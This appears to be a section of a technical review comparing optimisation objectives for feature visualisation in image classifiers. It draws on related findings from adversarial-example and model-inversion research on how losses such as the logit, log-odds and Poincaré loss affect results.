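A run with a strong gradient can still produce a confusing picture if the target responds to several kinds of input. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a unit in a middle layer that responds to human, cat and lion faces, although its nine highest-scoring photographs all show human faces. Each kind of input is a facet of the unit. Classes have facets too, since a network must recognise both green and red bell peppers as bell peppers. Simonyan and colleagues note that their pictures combine different aspects of a class in a single image. They maximised the logit, so softmax saturation cannot explain the mixture.

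A blend may be the best image for the objective. Suppose a logit depends on two unrelated patterns and the image vector has a fixed length of 1. Either pattern alone produces a response of 1. If the network adds their responses, an equal blend scores 1.41, so the ascent should produce the blend. If the network keeps only the larger response, the blend scores 0.71 and a single pattern is better. Deep networks contain both kinds of operation, so this arithmetic is not enough to predict which classes will give blended images.

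Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune developed their 2016 method to separate the facets. They suspected that different areas of a "bell pepper" image were moving towards different kinds of pepper, because nothing in the objective says which kind to draw. Their method chooses a facet through the starting image:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training images of a class through a variant of AlexNet, and record 4,096 activations for each image from the layer before the class outputs.
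2. Compress these numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, then to two with t-SNE, a technique that places similar items close together on a map.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means, which groups points around ten centres.
4. For each cluster, average the 15 images nearest the centre.
5. Start the ascent from this average and maximise the unit before the softmax, with total variation and random shifts as regularisers.

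The resulting images differed in content as well as colour. For "grocery store", the method produced rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. For "movie theater", it produced the rows of seats inside and the outside of the building. The images were more coherent than those in earlier work and had more natural colours. The network scored some of the "grocery store" images higher for "custard apple" or "fig" than for "grocery store". A recognisable image can therefore have a modest probability for its own class, particularly when the objective is the logit.

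Nguyen and colleagues also started the ascent from blends of two real photographs. It usually moved to one facet or the other and seldom produced a hybrid. In one bell pepper example, it reached neither facet and produced an image of a whole pepper with inconsistent colours. They suggest that whole peppers may be so common in the training images that many starting points lead to them.

These results support the idea that leaving the facet unspecified can spoil an image, but they do not measure how often this happens. The comparisons are visual, and the researchers chose some of the published examples by hand. Starting from an average photograph also provides realistic colours and a rough layout, which could improve an image even if its class had only one facet. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it starts the search closer to real images. *Feature Visualization* describes the method's success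 as limited.

Changing the starting image made little difference for many hidden units in the two layers before the class outputs. One unit responded to turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. Its image resembled a turtle with goggles whichever cluster average the run started from. The unit may combine unrelated concepts, or it may detect a circular outline that appears in all these photographs. Nguyen and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, even after using two attribution methods to find the pixels responsible.

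### Objectives that reward diversity

Another way to find facets is to optimise several images at once and reward differences between them. The diversity term in *Feature Visualization* compares the textures of the images. For each image, the program computes a table $G$ of how strongly every pair of channels in a layer responds at the same positions:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} a_i(x,y)\,a_j(x,y)$$

Here $a_i(x,y)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $(x,y)$. The program lowers the cosine similarity between the tables of different images while raising the original target. In one case, an ordinary run showed eyes and the top of a dog's head. The diverse images, some without eyes, suggested that the channel responded mainly to fur texture, and dataset photographs broadly supported this. For another channel, the images showed cats, foxes and cars. The diversity term can also add unrelated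 details, such as eyes, or make images differ in unnatural ways.

Cadena, Weis and colleagues, in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, add a diversity term that rewards a larger minimum distance between any two images in the batch. They don't use the average distance because it can be large even when the images form two tight groups that miss most of what a unit responds to. They first tested the method on a model of a visual cell that responds to stripes of one orientation wherever the light and dark bars fall. Without the diversity term, four of six runs ended on the same image, although every position of the bars produced more than 80 per cent of the maximum response.

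They then applied the method to VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier. In one early layer, the diversity term increased the smallest distance between images 2- to 100-fold, while average activation stayed above 90 per cent of its maximum. A network with random weights did not show this. The experiment concerns hidden units without a softmax, but it implies that repeated runs of any visualisation can agree on one image even when the unit responds almost as strongly to many others.

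Adding diversity terms means choosing more settings. Nguyen and colleagues ask in their survey how different two images should be and how to measure that difference. Tagade and Rumbelow combined a class logit with a diversity term in their entry to a contest for finding trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in a network. They report in *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) that the method probably needs larger batches and careful tuning when a class has many natural features, because the trigger is then only one of many facets.

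### High-frequency patterns

Frequency describes how quickly brightness and colour change from one pixel to the next. A blurred average contains mainly low frequencies, with gradual changes over large areas. The noise-like patterns from an unregularised ascent contain mainly high frequencies, with abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The usual remedies for blur and noise also work in opposite directions, so smoothing suppresses noise but makes an already blurred image worse.

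Part of the noise comes from the way networks shrink an image between layers. A max-pooling layer may divide its input into blocks of four values and keep only the largest in each. During backpropagation, that value receives the whole gradient and the other three receive none. A strided convolution moves its filter by more than one pixel at a time. If a filter three pixels wide moves in steps of two, it covers the pixels along a row alternately once and twice. In two dimensions, it covers some pixels four times and others only once. The gradient then tends to have a checkerboard pattern, even where the image is smooth.

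*Feature Visualization* shows checkerboard patterns in the size of the gradient and considers strided convolutions and pooling an important part of the explanation, though it says the patterns are not fully understood. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) studied attribution, which uses the same pixel gradients, and found more high-frequency content in the gradients of networks with max-pooling than in those with average pooling. In a ResNet, this content rose sharply at each max-pooling step. The experiment examined individual gradients, not an ascent over many steps. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) reports that the optimiser can amplify these frequencies during a run. It also reports that earlier methods gave few interpretable images for networks newer than VGG, such as ResNets. A poor image that seems to come from the objective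 may therefore come from the architecture.

A search without gradients can also find meaningless images with high scores, so the gradient is not the whole explanation. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm that changed images at random and kept the one to which the network gave the highest probability for each class. When the algorithm altered pixels independently, the network's median confidence reached only 21.59 per cent after 20,000 generations, but for 45 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes it found unrecognisable images with at least 99 per cent confidence. When it generated regular patterns instead, median confidence reached 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations.

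"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" gives as its leading explanation that a classifier learns only to separate classes. The range of images it assigns to a class can be far larger than the range of real photographs, so an image can lie deep inside the class and still look like nothing in the training set. Many of the paper's regular patterns contained distinctive details of the class. The "baseball" image had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" image had the animal's orange and the water's blue. These details were often repeated, and removing some of the copies usually lowered the classifier's confidence slightly. This helps to explain why visualisations often contain many ears or eyes without a complete animal.

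The evolutionary search did worse on cats and dogs, which have many closely related classes in ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the search had trouble finding an image that scored high for one breed and low for all the others, which a high softmax probability requires. They also suggest that the network may be harder to fool on these animals because it was trained on so many images of them. If competition between breeds is the reason, the difficulty comes from softmax but does not involve a vanishing gradient.

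### Telling the causes apart

A run's final picture seldom identifies the cause by itself. A researcher can learn more by recording the target's probability and logit, comparing the gradients of the objective and the penalty, and repeating the run from several starts:

| Cause | Probability and logit | Gradients at the end | Different starts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation against a regulariser | High probability, logit no longer rising | $d$ is long, but $(1-p)\,d$ only matches the penalty | Similar faint images | Derived |
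| Raw probability stuck at the start | Both close to their starting values | $d$ is long, but $p(1-p)\,d$ is tiny | Nearly blank with an L2 penalty, otherwise like the start | Derived |
| Overly strong regulariser | Probability may be low, logit flat | Penalty cancels most or all of $d$, or the whole logit gradient | Similar blurred images | Derived, and observed without figures |
| Blended facets | No typical value | No typical sign | Cluster averages may lead to distinct images | Observed without figures |
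| High-frequency patterns | High probability, often a high logit | Strong high-frequency content | Similar texture, different details | Observed; effect of pooling measured |

No study has tested this whole set of signs as a diagnosis, but research on attribution gives some support to the gradient comparison. In an example from *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, ResNet-18 identifies an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The attribution map computed from the softmax output fails to highlight the animal, but the map computed from the logit highlights it correctly.

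A high probability is weak evidence, because faded images, blends and noise can all have one. Agreement between runs from different starts is also ambiguous, because the target may have a single facet, the penalty may pull every run towards the same average, or one facet may give a slightly stronger response than the others. Distinct, recognisable images from runs started at different cluster averages are better evidence of several facets. Even then, the researcher should compare each result with its starting image, because a stalled run will still show the blurred average it started from.

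None of these studies measures how much saturation contributes to poor images. *Feature Visualization* comes closest, briefly reporting that a log-sum-exp form of the softmax objective, meant to be easier to optimise, seemed no better than the raw probability. This is some evidence that gradient size is not the main problem, but the article gives no figures or settings for the comparison.

A researcher could estimate how much of the problem is due to saturation by comparing images made by maximising the probability with images made by maximising the log-odds. The images would have to be matched for contrast, because the linear example shows that maximising the log-odds can give a better image just by strengthening the same pattern. If the log-odds images were still more recognisable at equal contrast, saturation would have changed the images' content. Repeating the runs from cluster averages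 would show whether the log-odds images were still more recognisable when the starting image already specified a facet.

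## Does maximising the logit solve the problem?

Most researchers avoid softmax saturation by maximising the logit instead of the softmax probability. The gradient is then $\nabla z_c$, which has no factor that shrinks as the probability approaches 1, so gradient ascent can keep strengthening the image. This removes one cause of faint images but does not address high-frequency patterns or blended facets. It also creates new problems, because the target class can have a high logit while other classes have equal or higher ones.

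### Why researchers chose the logit

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit in 2013 because an optimiser can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of other classes, and they wanted it to concentrate on the class in question. Their reason was unrelated to vanishing gradients. They also tried maximising the probability, and took the disappointing images as confirmation of their reasoning. But, as the previous section explained, a stalled run could have produced the same result.

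Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert repeated the argument in *Feature Visualization* (2017) and wrote that, in their experience, logits gave better-looking images. They also offered a rival explanation, that the softmax is hard to optimise through. Researchers who make adversarial examples sometimes have this difficulty and avoid it by using an equivalent expression with the log-sum-exp of the logits. As already mentioned, this form did not seem better than the raw probability.

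If small gradients were the problem, a better-scaled objective should have helped. It did not, which seems to support Simonyan and colleagues' explanation, but how strongly depends on two details missing from the article.

One is the formula. A log-sum-exp form of the softmax objective most naturally means the log-probability:

$$\log p_c = z_c - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The sum here includes the target class. This objective avoids the raw probability's saturation near 0 but not its saturation near 1. If Olah and colleagues used it with plain gradient ascent, their result is evidence only against saturation near 0 as the cause of poor images, because saturation near 1 would have affected both objectives equally. If they left the target class out of the sum, they were maximising the log-odds, and their result is also evidence against saturation near 1.

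The other detail is that Olah and colleagues made most of their images with Adam, which divides the gradient by a running measure of its recent size. This largely cancels a slowly changing factor such as $p(1-p)$, so Adam should produce similar images from the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds. The log-sum-exp form would therefore have brought little improvement with Adam, even if small gradients do spoil images under plain gradient ascent. The advantage of logits over probabilities would be more informative, because Adam would have compensated for most of the difference in gradient size but not for the difference in direction.

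The report therefore supports the direction explanation if the comparison used Adam or the log-odds, but it provides little evidence about saturation near 1 if the comparison used plain ascent on the log-probability. Either way, the report is an informal impression.

### The case for the log-probability

Nguyen and colleagues lean the other way in their 2019 survey. They suggest that the probability performed poorly because of ill-conditioned optimisation, and not because its gradient includes the logits of other classes. Their comparison of three derivatives first appeared in a paper by Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*:

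| Objective | Gradient | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | $\nabla z_c$ | Works well in practice, but may also excite other classes |
| Probability | $p_c\big(\nabla z_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j\big)$ | Poor results, perhaps because of ill-conditioning |
| Log-probability | $\nabla z_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j$ | Well behaved, and correct for sampling images of a class |

The fault that Nguyen and colleagues identify in the 2016 paper is that the probability's gradient goes to zero as the probability does. This differs from the usual meaning of ill-conditioning, which is that an objective is much steeper in some directions than in others, so no single step size suits it. The vanishing gradient causes the slow start calculated earlier, and taking the logarithm removes it. Nguyen and colleagues think the log-probability may behave well because its gradient includes the target logit's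 gradient without a multiplier.

That holds only while the probability is low. The sum in the table includes the target class, so at a probability of 0.99 the formula adds $\nabla z_c$ and then subtracts $0.99\,\nabla z_c$, leaving 1 per cent of it. The survey's explanation therefore accounts for a slow start but not for saturation near 1.

The survey also gives a theoretical reason to prefer the log-probability, extending the Bayes' rule argument from the previous section. A program that follows the gradient of the log-probability plus the log-density of real images, adding a little noise at each step, draws approximate samples of the class. If the logit replaced the log-probability, the program would sample from a different distribution. This argument is strong when the goal is to produce typical images of a class, but weaker when the goal is to learn what raises the class's score.

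Nguyen and colleagues used the log-probability throughout their 2016 experiments, found that it worked well and recommended it. Most of those experiments used a trained image generator instead of adjusting pixels directly, so they are weak evidence about ordinary pixel ascent. The group also reproduced an earlier generator method, maximising the log-probability instead of the logit, and got the same kind of images with the same lack of variety. The choice may therefore matter less when a generator already keeps the images realistic.

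### A target without an upper limit

A logit can keep rising as long as the program finds changes that raise it. The run ends when a penalty balances the gradient, the pixels reach their limits or the steps run out. The researcher's choice of penalty largely determines the picture's contrast, as with the log-odds in the previous section's linear example.

The logit itself gives little guidance on when to stop, because its usual range varies between networks and, as Ozbulak and colleagues found in ResNet-50, between classes. *Image Generation with Classification Models I*, an online tutorial with code, sets an arbitrary target of 200 for InceptionV3, another ImageNet classifier, and minimises

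$$|200 - z_c| + 0.001\sum_i |x_i|$$

where the $x_i$ are the pixel values. Below 200 this is ordinary logit ascent with a penalty on the pixels.

After 100 steps, most classes in the tutorial had images that were not very recognisable, with features muddled or scattered across the picture. A minority did somewhat better, including "washing machine", which had small round doors inside distorted rectangles. More classes became recognisable when the program also blurred the image during most of the run. The objective had no softmax in either case, so saturation at the output cannot explain the poor images.

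A higher logit does not reliably mean a better picture either. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the generator method that the group later reproduced, found no correlation between how strongly a unit responded and how recognisable its image was. The researchers chose the number of steps, step size and penalty by random search, keeping the settings that gave the best-looking images.

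### Lookalike classes

The hartebeest and impala example comes from the same paper. Nguyen and colleagues looked through the images for all the output units of an ImageNet classifier and found many pairs hard to tell apart, including baboon and macaque. To check whether their method was at fault, they compared the images with the four training photographs that activated each class most. The photographs looked alike too. Where the photographs differed, the synthetic images often differed in the same way. For example, the impala had longer horns and a yellower coat than the hartebeest, and the bullfrog was often darker and rougher than the tree frog.

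The Indian and African elephants did not differ clearly in either the photographs or the synthetic images. Nguyen and colleagues then maximised the softmax probability to bring out their differences, and obtained distinctive patterns. This is evidence that competition between classes can add information to a visualisation. But they called the result preliminary, did not publish the images, and said the patterns would need more work to interpret.

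Maximising one logit can even raise another class's logit above it, as Nguyen and colleagues point out in their survey, so the network may classify the finished image as something else. This could partly explain why ResNet50 misclassified most of the images from two recent methods, as mentioned earlier. One was MACO, which fixes how much of each spatial frequency an image contains and optimises only how the frequencies line up. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes MACO's class visualisations as maximising a single logit. However, a run that fails to raise the target logit much would also produce misclassified images, and we can't tell the two cases apart from the accuracy figure alone.

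### Logits that rise together

Logit ascent also rewards changes that make no difference to the classification. Take images A and B from the three-class example, and add an image C whose logits are each 6 higher than those of image A:

| | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bee logit | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Fly logit | 2 | −5 | 8 |
| Car logit | 1 | −6 | 7 |
| Probability of "bee" | 0.844 | 0.997 | 0.844 |
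| Log-probability of "bee" | −0.170 | −0.003 | −0.170 |
| Log-odds of "bee" | 1.69 | 5.69 | 1.69 |
| Bee logit minus best competitor | 2 | 6 | 2 |

C has by far the highest bee logit, but by every other measure it is no better than A, because its logits are all 6 higher than A's and this shared increase cancels out.

The same thing can happen at each step of a run. Suppose one pattern raises all three logits at a rate of 1, and another raises only the bee logit, at a rate of 0.5. The logit gradient gives the shared pattern twice the weight of the bee pattern, while the gradient of the log-odds gives it no weight. If sharp edges raised every logit equally, logit ascent would fill the picture with edges unrelated to bees.

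*Image Generation with Classification Models I* justifies its pixel penalty on the grounds that the trivial way to raise one logit is to raise them all. The pixel penalty weakens the shared pattern and the bee pattern alike, whereas a penalty on the competitors' logits would discourage the shared pattern specifically. The paper is therefore wrong to treat penalising the pixels as equivalent to penalising the final layer's activations, which it does because the weights are frozen.

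### Objectives that compare classes

Two objectives take account of the competitors without the fading gradient of the log-probability. One is the log-odds. The other replaces their log-sum-exp term with the largest competitor's logit:

$$m = z_c - \max_{j\neq c} z_j, \qquad \nabla m = \nabla z_c - \nabla z_k$$

Here $k$ is the strongest competitor at the current step. With $C$ classes, the log-odds always lie between $m - \log(C-1)$ and $m$, so for 1,000 classes the two objectives differ by at most 6.9. The difference is largest when all the competitors have equal logits. In that case, the strongest competitor can change from step to step, which abruptly changes the direction of ascent for $m$. The log-odds avoid this because they shift their weight between competitors gradually.

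| Objective | Gradient size | Selectivity | Stopping behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Length of $\nabla z_c$, no softmax factor | None; shared features count in full | No upper limit; needs a penalty, pixel limits or a step count |
| Log-probability | Length of $d$ times $1-p$; strong at first, fades near 1 | Against all competitors, the strongest most | Slows down near $p = 1$; with a penalty it may stop too early |
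| Log-odds | Length of $d$, no softmax factor | Against all competitors, the strongest most | No upper limit, but any chosen probability gives a threshold |
| Target minus best competitor | Length of $\nabla z_c - \nabla z_k$, no softmax factor | Against the current strongest competitor only | No upper limit; above 0 the target is the top class |

A log-odds value of 4.6 corresponds to a probability of 0.99 in every network, so a program that maximises the log-odds can stop at a chosen confidence without relying on a fading gradient to reach it. The researcher still has to choose the confidence, and the run may reach it before the image is clear.

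Subtracting the average of the competitors' logits would also cancel a shared increase. But with 1,000 classes, each competitor would have a weight of only about 0.001, so the impala would have almost no effect on the hartebeest image. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* compared attribution heatmaps for VGG-16 and found that subtracting the mean produced maps extremely similar to the originals, because the scaling factor was so small. Subtracting the strongest competitor instead made the maps for the two most probable classes exact inverses of each other. Weighting the competitors by their probabilities gave a similar comparison with more detail, since it could include several classes at once.

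*DiffGradCAM* (2025), another attribution method, offers both the mean and the log-sum-exp, and recommends the mean when the other logits are spread out and the log-sum-exp when one competitor dominates. One competitor dominates with lookalike classes, so this advice favours the log-odds for them. But a heatmap uses the gradient at one photograph, while an ascent run follows the gradient for hundreds of steps, over which a small difference in direction can build up.

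These objectives also bring back the problem that Simonyan and colleagues wanted to avoid. In the example, image B has the highest log-odds but the lowest bee logit. Subtracting the fly logit removes features that the bee and fly share, but it also inevitably rewards the program for lowering the fly logit. The resulting image shows what separates the bee from its competitors, which may include things that merely count against flies. Maximising the bee logit alone avoids this, but the image may then include things that raise every class's score.

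Recording both the target logit and the log-odds would help a researcher interpret images made by maximising either one. If the log-odds rise while the target logit falls, the program is raising the log-odds mainly by lowering the logits of competing classes. If the target logit rises while the log-odds stay level, the program is adding evidence that the competing classes share.

### Objectives in recent work

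The logit remains a common choice for class images, usually with a brief justification. Zhu and Cangelosi used it in 2025 for three convolutional networks (MobileNet, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2) and for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and exchanges information between all of them. They chose the logit because a high probability need not mean a high logit. That reason follows from what they set out to visualise and requires no evidence about image quality, and they did not compare objectives.

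All four networks produced the expected colours and textures: red and black spots for the ladybird, orange and black wings for the monarch butterfly, and yellow-green clusters for the pineapple. The pictures differed in structure even though the objective was the same. MobileNet tended to repeat the object many times, InceptionV3 gave more coherent layouts, and the transformer's pictures were diffuse and lacked clear outlines. Zhu and Cangelosi report that optimisation becomes harder as models grow, particularly for large vision transformers, whose gradients tend to be less informative. Leaving out the softmax does not remove that difficulty, because it arises in the layers before the softmax.

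They also made adversarial examples by starting from a photograph and maximising the logit of a wrong class for 30 steps. They penalised the total variation of the changes and tightly limited how much each pixel could change. ResNet50V2 and the transformer then misclassified photographs, such as one of a ladybird, that looked almost unchanged. Raising a logit, like raising a probability, does not necessarily add anything a person would recognise.

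In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) visualised tissue and cancer classes in a vision transformer trained on microscope slides. They ran each ascent for 8,192 steps, by which point it had consistently converged. They chose to maximise raw logits because, they write, these gave the most coherent and recognisable images, but they report no numbers to support this.

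Four pathologists then labelled real and synthetic images. Gustav and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For the nine tissue classes, kappa fell from 0.75 on real images to 0.31 on the logit images. Overlapping cancers, such as those of the colon and rectum, were especially hard to separate. The logit's lack of selectivity may have contributed, but the pathologists also agreed less about real images of the cancer classes, so much of the overlap is probably in the tissue. Log-odds images of the same classes would help show how much of the difficulty came from the objective.

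Some recent methods treat class outputs and hidden units differently. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises a text prompt for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, so that the generated image activates a chosen part of a classifier. It maximises the logarithm of the output for a class and the raw activation for a hidden feature. This matches the survey's recommendation for classes, again combined with a strong image prior. Hidden features usually have no softmax to avoid, and *SALVE* maximises the activation of its autoencoder features directly.

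Görgün and colleagues have stopped maximising a response altogether. They argue that maximisation itself encourages repetition, since each extra copy of a feature can raise the activation further. Their method, VITAL, takes real images of the class and makes the synthetic image's activations follow a similar distribution:

1. Run the reference images through the network and record the activations of each channel in a few layers.
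2. Sort each channel's activations by size and average the sorted lists over the reference images.
3. Sort the synthetic image's activations in the same channel and pair them with the reference values by rank.
4. Change the pixels to reduce the squared differences between the pairs.

An image with too many copies of an eye would produce more high activations than the photographs do, and the program would reduce them. The gradient fades as the distributions converge, but by then the image has the intended statistics. A class probability, by contrast, can approach 1 while the picture is still faint. However, the method needs suitable photographs, and for a class output its basic form matches everything those photographs have in common, including backgrounds that may have little effect on the class score.

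## What do experiments on adversarial examples and model inversion add?

Researchers working on adversarial examples and model inversion use much the same optimisation loop and count how often it succeeds. In the adversarial work, the goal is to make the network choose a particular wrong class. Model inversion tries to reconstruct what a class in the private training data looks like, such as one person's face. Researchers in both fields encountered fading softmax gradients, and several groups compared loss functions while keeping the rest of the set-up fixed. A loss is an objective with its sign reversed, so the program lowers it. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the log-probability of the target class.

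### Seven objectives for one attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes a classifier choose a target class for an image $x$. Their program minimised

$$\|\delta\| + c\, f(x+\delta)$$

where $f$ measures how far the target is from winning and $c$ sets its weight. The size of the change acts as a regulariser. They tried seven versions of $f$ on 1,000 cases with handwritten digits, searched for the best $c$ each time, and ran 10,000 steps of Adam for every value they tried. These are the results for four of the seven, with randomly chosen target classes:

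| What $f$ depends on | Success rate | Average change in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Target probability | 55% | 4.03 |
| Logarithm of the target probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| Target probability minus best competitor's | 44% | 3.22 |
| Target logit minus best competitor's | 100% | 3.47 |

The first two rows come closest in this literature to testing gradient size alone, because their gradients share the direction $d$ and differ only in length. Two other ways of keeping pixel values within range raised the success rate of the raw probability to 71 per cent, still well short of 100. The gradients in the last two rows differ in direction as well as size, so those rows cannot distinguish between the explanations.

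Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the start of the run. The gradient was about a millionth near the original image and about a half near the finished adversarial example. $c$ had to be about a million on average to overcome the distance penalty at the start, so the penalty had little effect once the gradient had grown. Adam could not correct this because it rescales the sum of the two gradients, not each one separately. The linear example with a raw probability got stuck near the average image for the same reason. But the adversarial runs only had to make the target the top class, so they provide little evidence about saturation near 1.

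The second row needs some caution. Its printed formula takes the logarithm of a negative number and is presumably a misprint for $-\log(2p)$. The corrected formula would differ from cross-entropy only by a constant, yet the paper lists cross-entropy separately, with the same success rate and a larger average change of 4.35. The paper also describes the gradient of cross-entropy as tiny at the start, which is true of the gradient of the raw probability but not of its logarithm.

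### A defence that worked by saturation

The same paper describes how saturation stopped attacks almost completely in one case. Defensive distillation trains a network with its logits divided by a large constant, here 100, then removes the division. The network compensates with larger logits during training. Carlini and Wagner found that the average total size of the ten logits rose from 5.8 to 482. Without the division, softmax returned probabilities so extreme that 32-bit arithmetic rounded the gradient to zero, and the success rate of earlier attacks had fallen from 95 to 0.5 per cent.

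Attacks that used the difference between logits succeeded every time. Dividing the logits by 100 again before the softmax also made an attack that used cross-entropy work again. In an earlier note, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), the same two researchers had shrunk the softmax inputs, made two other minor changes and reached a success rate of 96.4 per cent. Shrinking the inputs also evens out the weights of the competing classes, which changes the gradient's direction a little. But the main problem here was the gradient's size, because a gradient of exactly zero has no direction to correct.

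Two attacks did not fit this pattern. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step using only the sign of each pixel's gradient, still failed after the division, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Another attack failed even though it already used logits. It gave equal weight to changes in the target class and the least likely class, although changes in the least likely class hardly affect the classification. Taking the gradient before the softmax was therefore not enough when the attack weighted the competing classes badly.

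### More steps with cross-entropy and with the logit

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, tested how losses perform over longer runs. They altered photographs by at most 16 brightness levels per pixel, using one network's gradients, and checked whether a second network also chose the target class. They compared cross-entropy, the plain logit, and a combination of two losses called Po+Trip, which an earlier group had designed to counter fading gradients. With ResNet-50 supplying the gradients and DenseNet-121 as the second network, the success rates were:

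| Loss | After 20 steps | After 100 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Po+Trip | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

After 20 steps the three losses look almost equal. The logit's lead appears only later, when cross-entropy has nearly stopped improving.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this lead to the logit's constant gradient, but their update rule makes that explanation unlikely. The rule uses only the gradient's sign and moves each pixel by a fixed amount. The momentum term also divides each new gradient by its total size before adding it. A gradient 10,000 times smaller therefore produces the same step, and in exact arithmetic the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds would have produced the same image. The gain must have come from the gradient's direction. Either $\nabla z_c$ transfers better between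 networks than $d$, or rounding had dropped the target's term from the cross-entropy gradient, as happens in 32-bit arithmetic at high log-odds. The same objection applies to their suggestion that Po+Trip sometimes did badly because its growing gradient made the steps too large.

Cross-entropy did better than the logit when the target was already the network's second choice for the photograph, succeeding in 89.9 per cent of cases against 83.8. When the target was the least likely of 1,000 classes, the logit did better, with 52.8 per cent against 25.1. A second-choice target mainly has to overtake one rival, and cross-entropy lowers that rival's score most strongly, which may explain why it did better there. With an ensemble of networks similar to the one under test, both losses reached about 88 per cent after 100 steps.

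Two further experiments come closer to feature visualisation. In one, Zhao and colleagues started from random noise and put no limit on the changes. DenseNet-121 classified 69.3 per cent of the cross-entropy images, 84.1 per cent of the logit images and 88.1 per cent of the Po+Trip images as the intended class. In the other, they started from a plain grey image, made one pattern for each ImageNet class within the 16-level limit, and added each pattern to 1,000 photographs. The cross-entropy patterns made VGG-16 assign 20.1 per cent of the photographs to the target class, and the logit patterns 65.9 per cent. For ResNet-50, the figures were 9.2 and 22.8 per cent. Zhao and colleagues also thought the logit patterns looked more like their classes, but did not ask viewers to judge them.

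Later work qualifies the case for the plain logit. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tracked the logits of 50 adversarial examples. With cross-entropy, the gap between the target logit and those of competing classes grew in the first few steps and then levelled off. With the logit loss, the gap kept growing, but the competitors' logits also rose a great deal, which is the shared increase described in the previous section. A follow-up, *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), reports that rescaling the logits to widen this gap gave higher success rates than the plain logit. However, Zhao and colleagues had found that optimising the difference between the target logit and its highest competitor did consistently worse than optimising the plain logit. Competing classes seem to matter, but these results do not settle how much weight they should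 have.

### The Poincaré loss

Model inversion usually uses a trained image generator and adjusts its input, a short list of numbers called a latent vector. In *Plug & Play Attacks*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) noticed that with cross-entropy loss, the face changed mostly while the target's probability was low. Once the probability was high, the gradient shrank and the result kept many features of the starting face.

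They replaced cross-entropy with the Poincaré loss, a distance from hyperbolic geometry:

$$L = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\|u-v\|^2}{(1-\|u\|^2)(1-\|v\|^2)}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the list of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values, and $v$ has 0.9999 for the target class and 0 for the others. As the length of $u$ approaches 1, the first bracket in the denominator approaches zero, which makes the distance steeper. The gradient therefore remains usable at probabilities where the cross-entropy gradient has almost vanished.

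The formula also changes what counts as a good image. Applied to the three images from the earlier bee example, it gives:

| | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits for bee, fly, car | 4, 2, 1 | 1, −5, −6 | 10, 8, 7 |
| Probability of "bee" | 0.844 | 0.997 | 0.844 |
| Bee's entry in $u$ | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Poincaré loss (lower is better) | 9.21 | 10.70 | 9.71 |

Image B has the highest probability and the worst Poincaré loss. The loss is lowest when the target logit is positive and all the others are close to zero, so lowering the other logits far below zero makes it worse. This prevents the optimiser from reaching a high probability by suppressing the other classes, which was the concern of Simonyan and colleagues. The Poincaré loss thus changes both the size and the direction of the gradient.

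Struppek and colleagues ran their attack on a face classifier with each loss, changing nothing else. A separate classifier, trained on the same people, recognised the intended person in 93.95 per cent of images made with the Poincaré loss and 76.02 per cent of those made with cross-entropy. FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, improved from 50.47 with cross-entropy to 46.30 with the Poincaré loss. The standard version of the attack uses Adam, which should largely cancel a slow fall in gradient size, so the gradient's direction probably contributed to the improvement, unless its size fell faster than Adam's running average could follow. A run with the log-odds would have helped to show whether direction mattered.

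Other groups have confirmed parts of this result. *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023) measured gradients throughout attacks on VGG-16, averaged over 100 people. The cross-entropy gradient quickly fell to almost zero. A max-margin loss, which compares the target logit with the largest other logit, kept a steadier gradient than the Poincaré loss. With the max-margin loss, the target logit also kept rising after it had levelled off with the other two. *MIBench* (2024) compared losses within the Plug & Play attack and found that the Poincaré loss worked best when the attack used only the target network. When the attack also used three other networks trained to imitate the target, using the logit as the loss worked best, at 94.5 per cent.

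A better loss does not help if the network gives erratic gradients. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) studied classifiers trained with negative label smoothing, which sets the target label slightly above 1 and the others slightly below 0. With both cross-entropy and the Poincaré loss, the gradient's direction changed so much between consecutive steps that the attack made poor progress.

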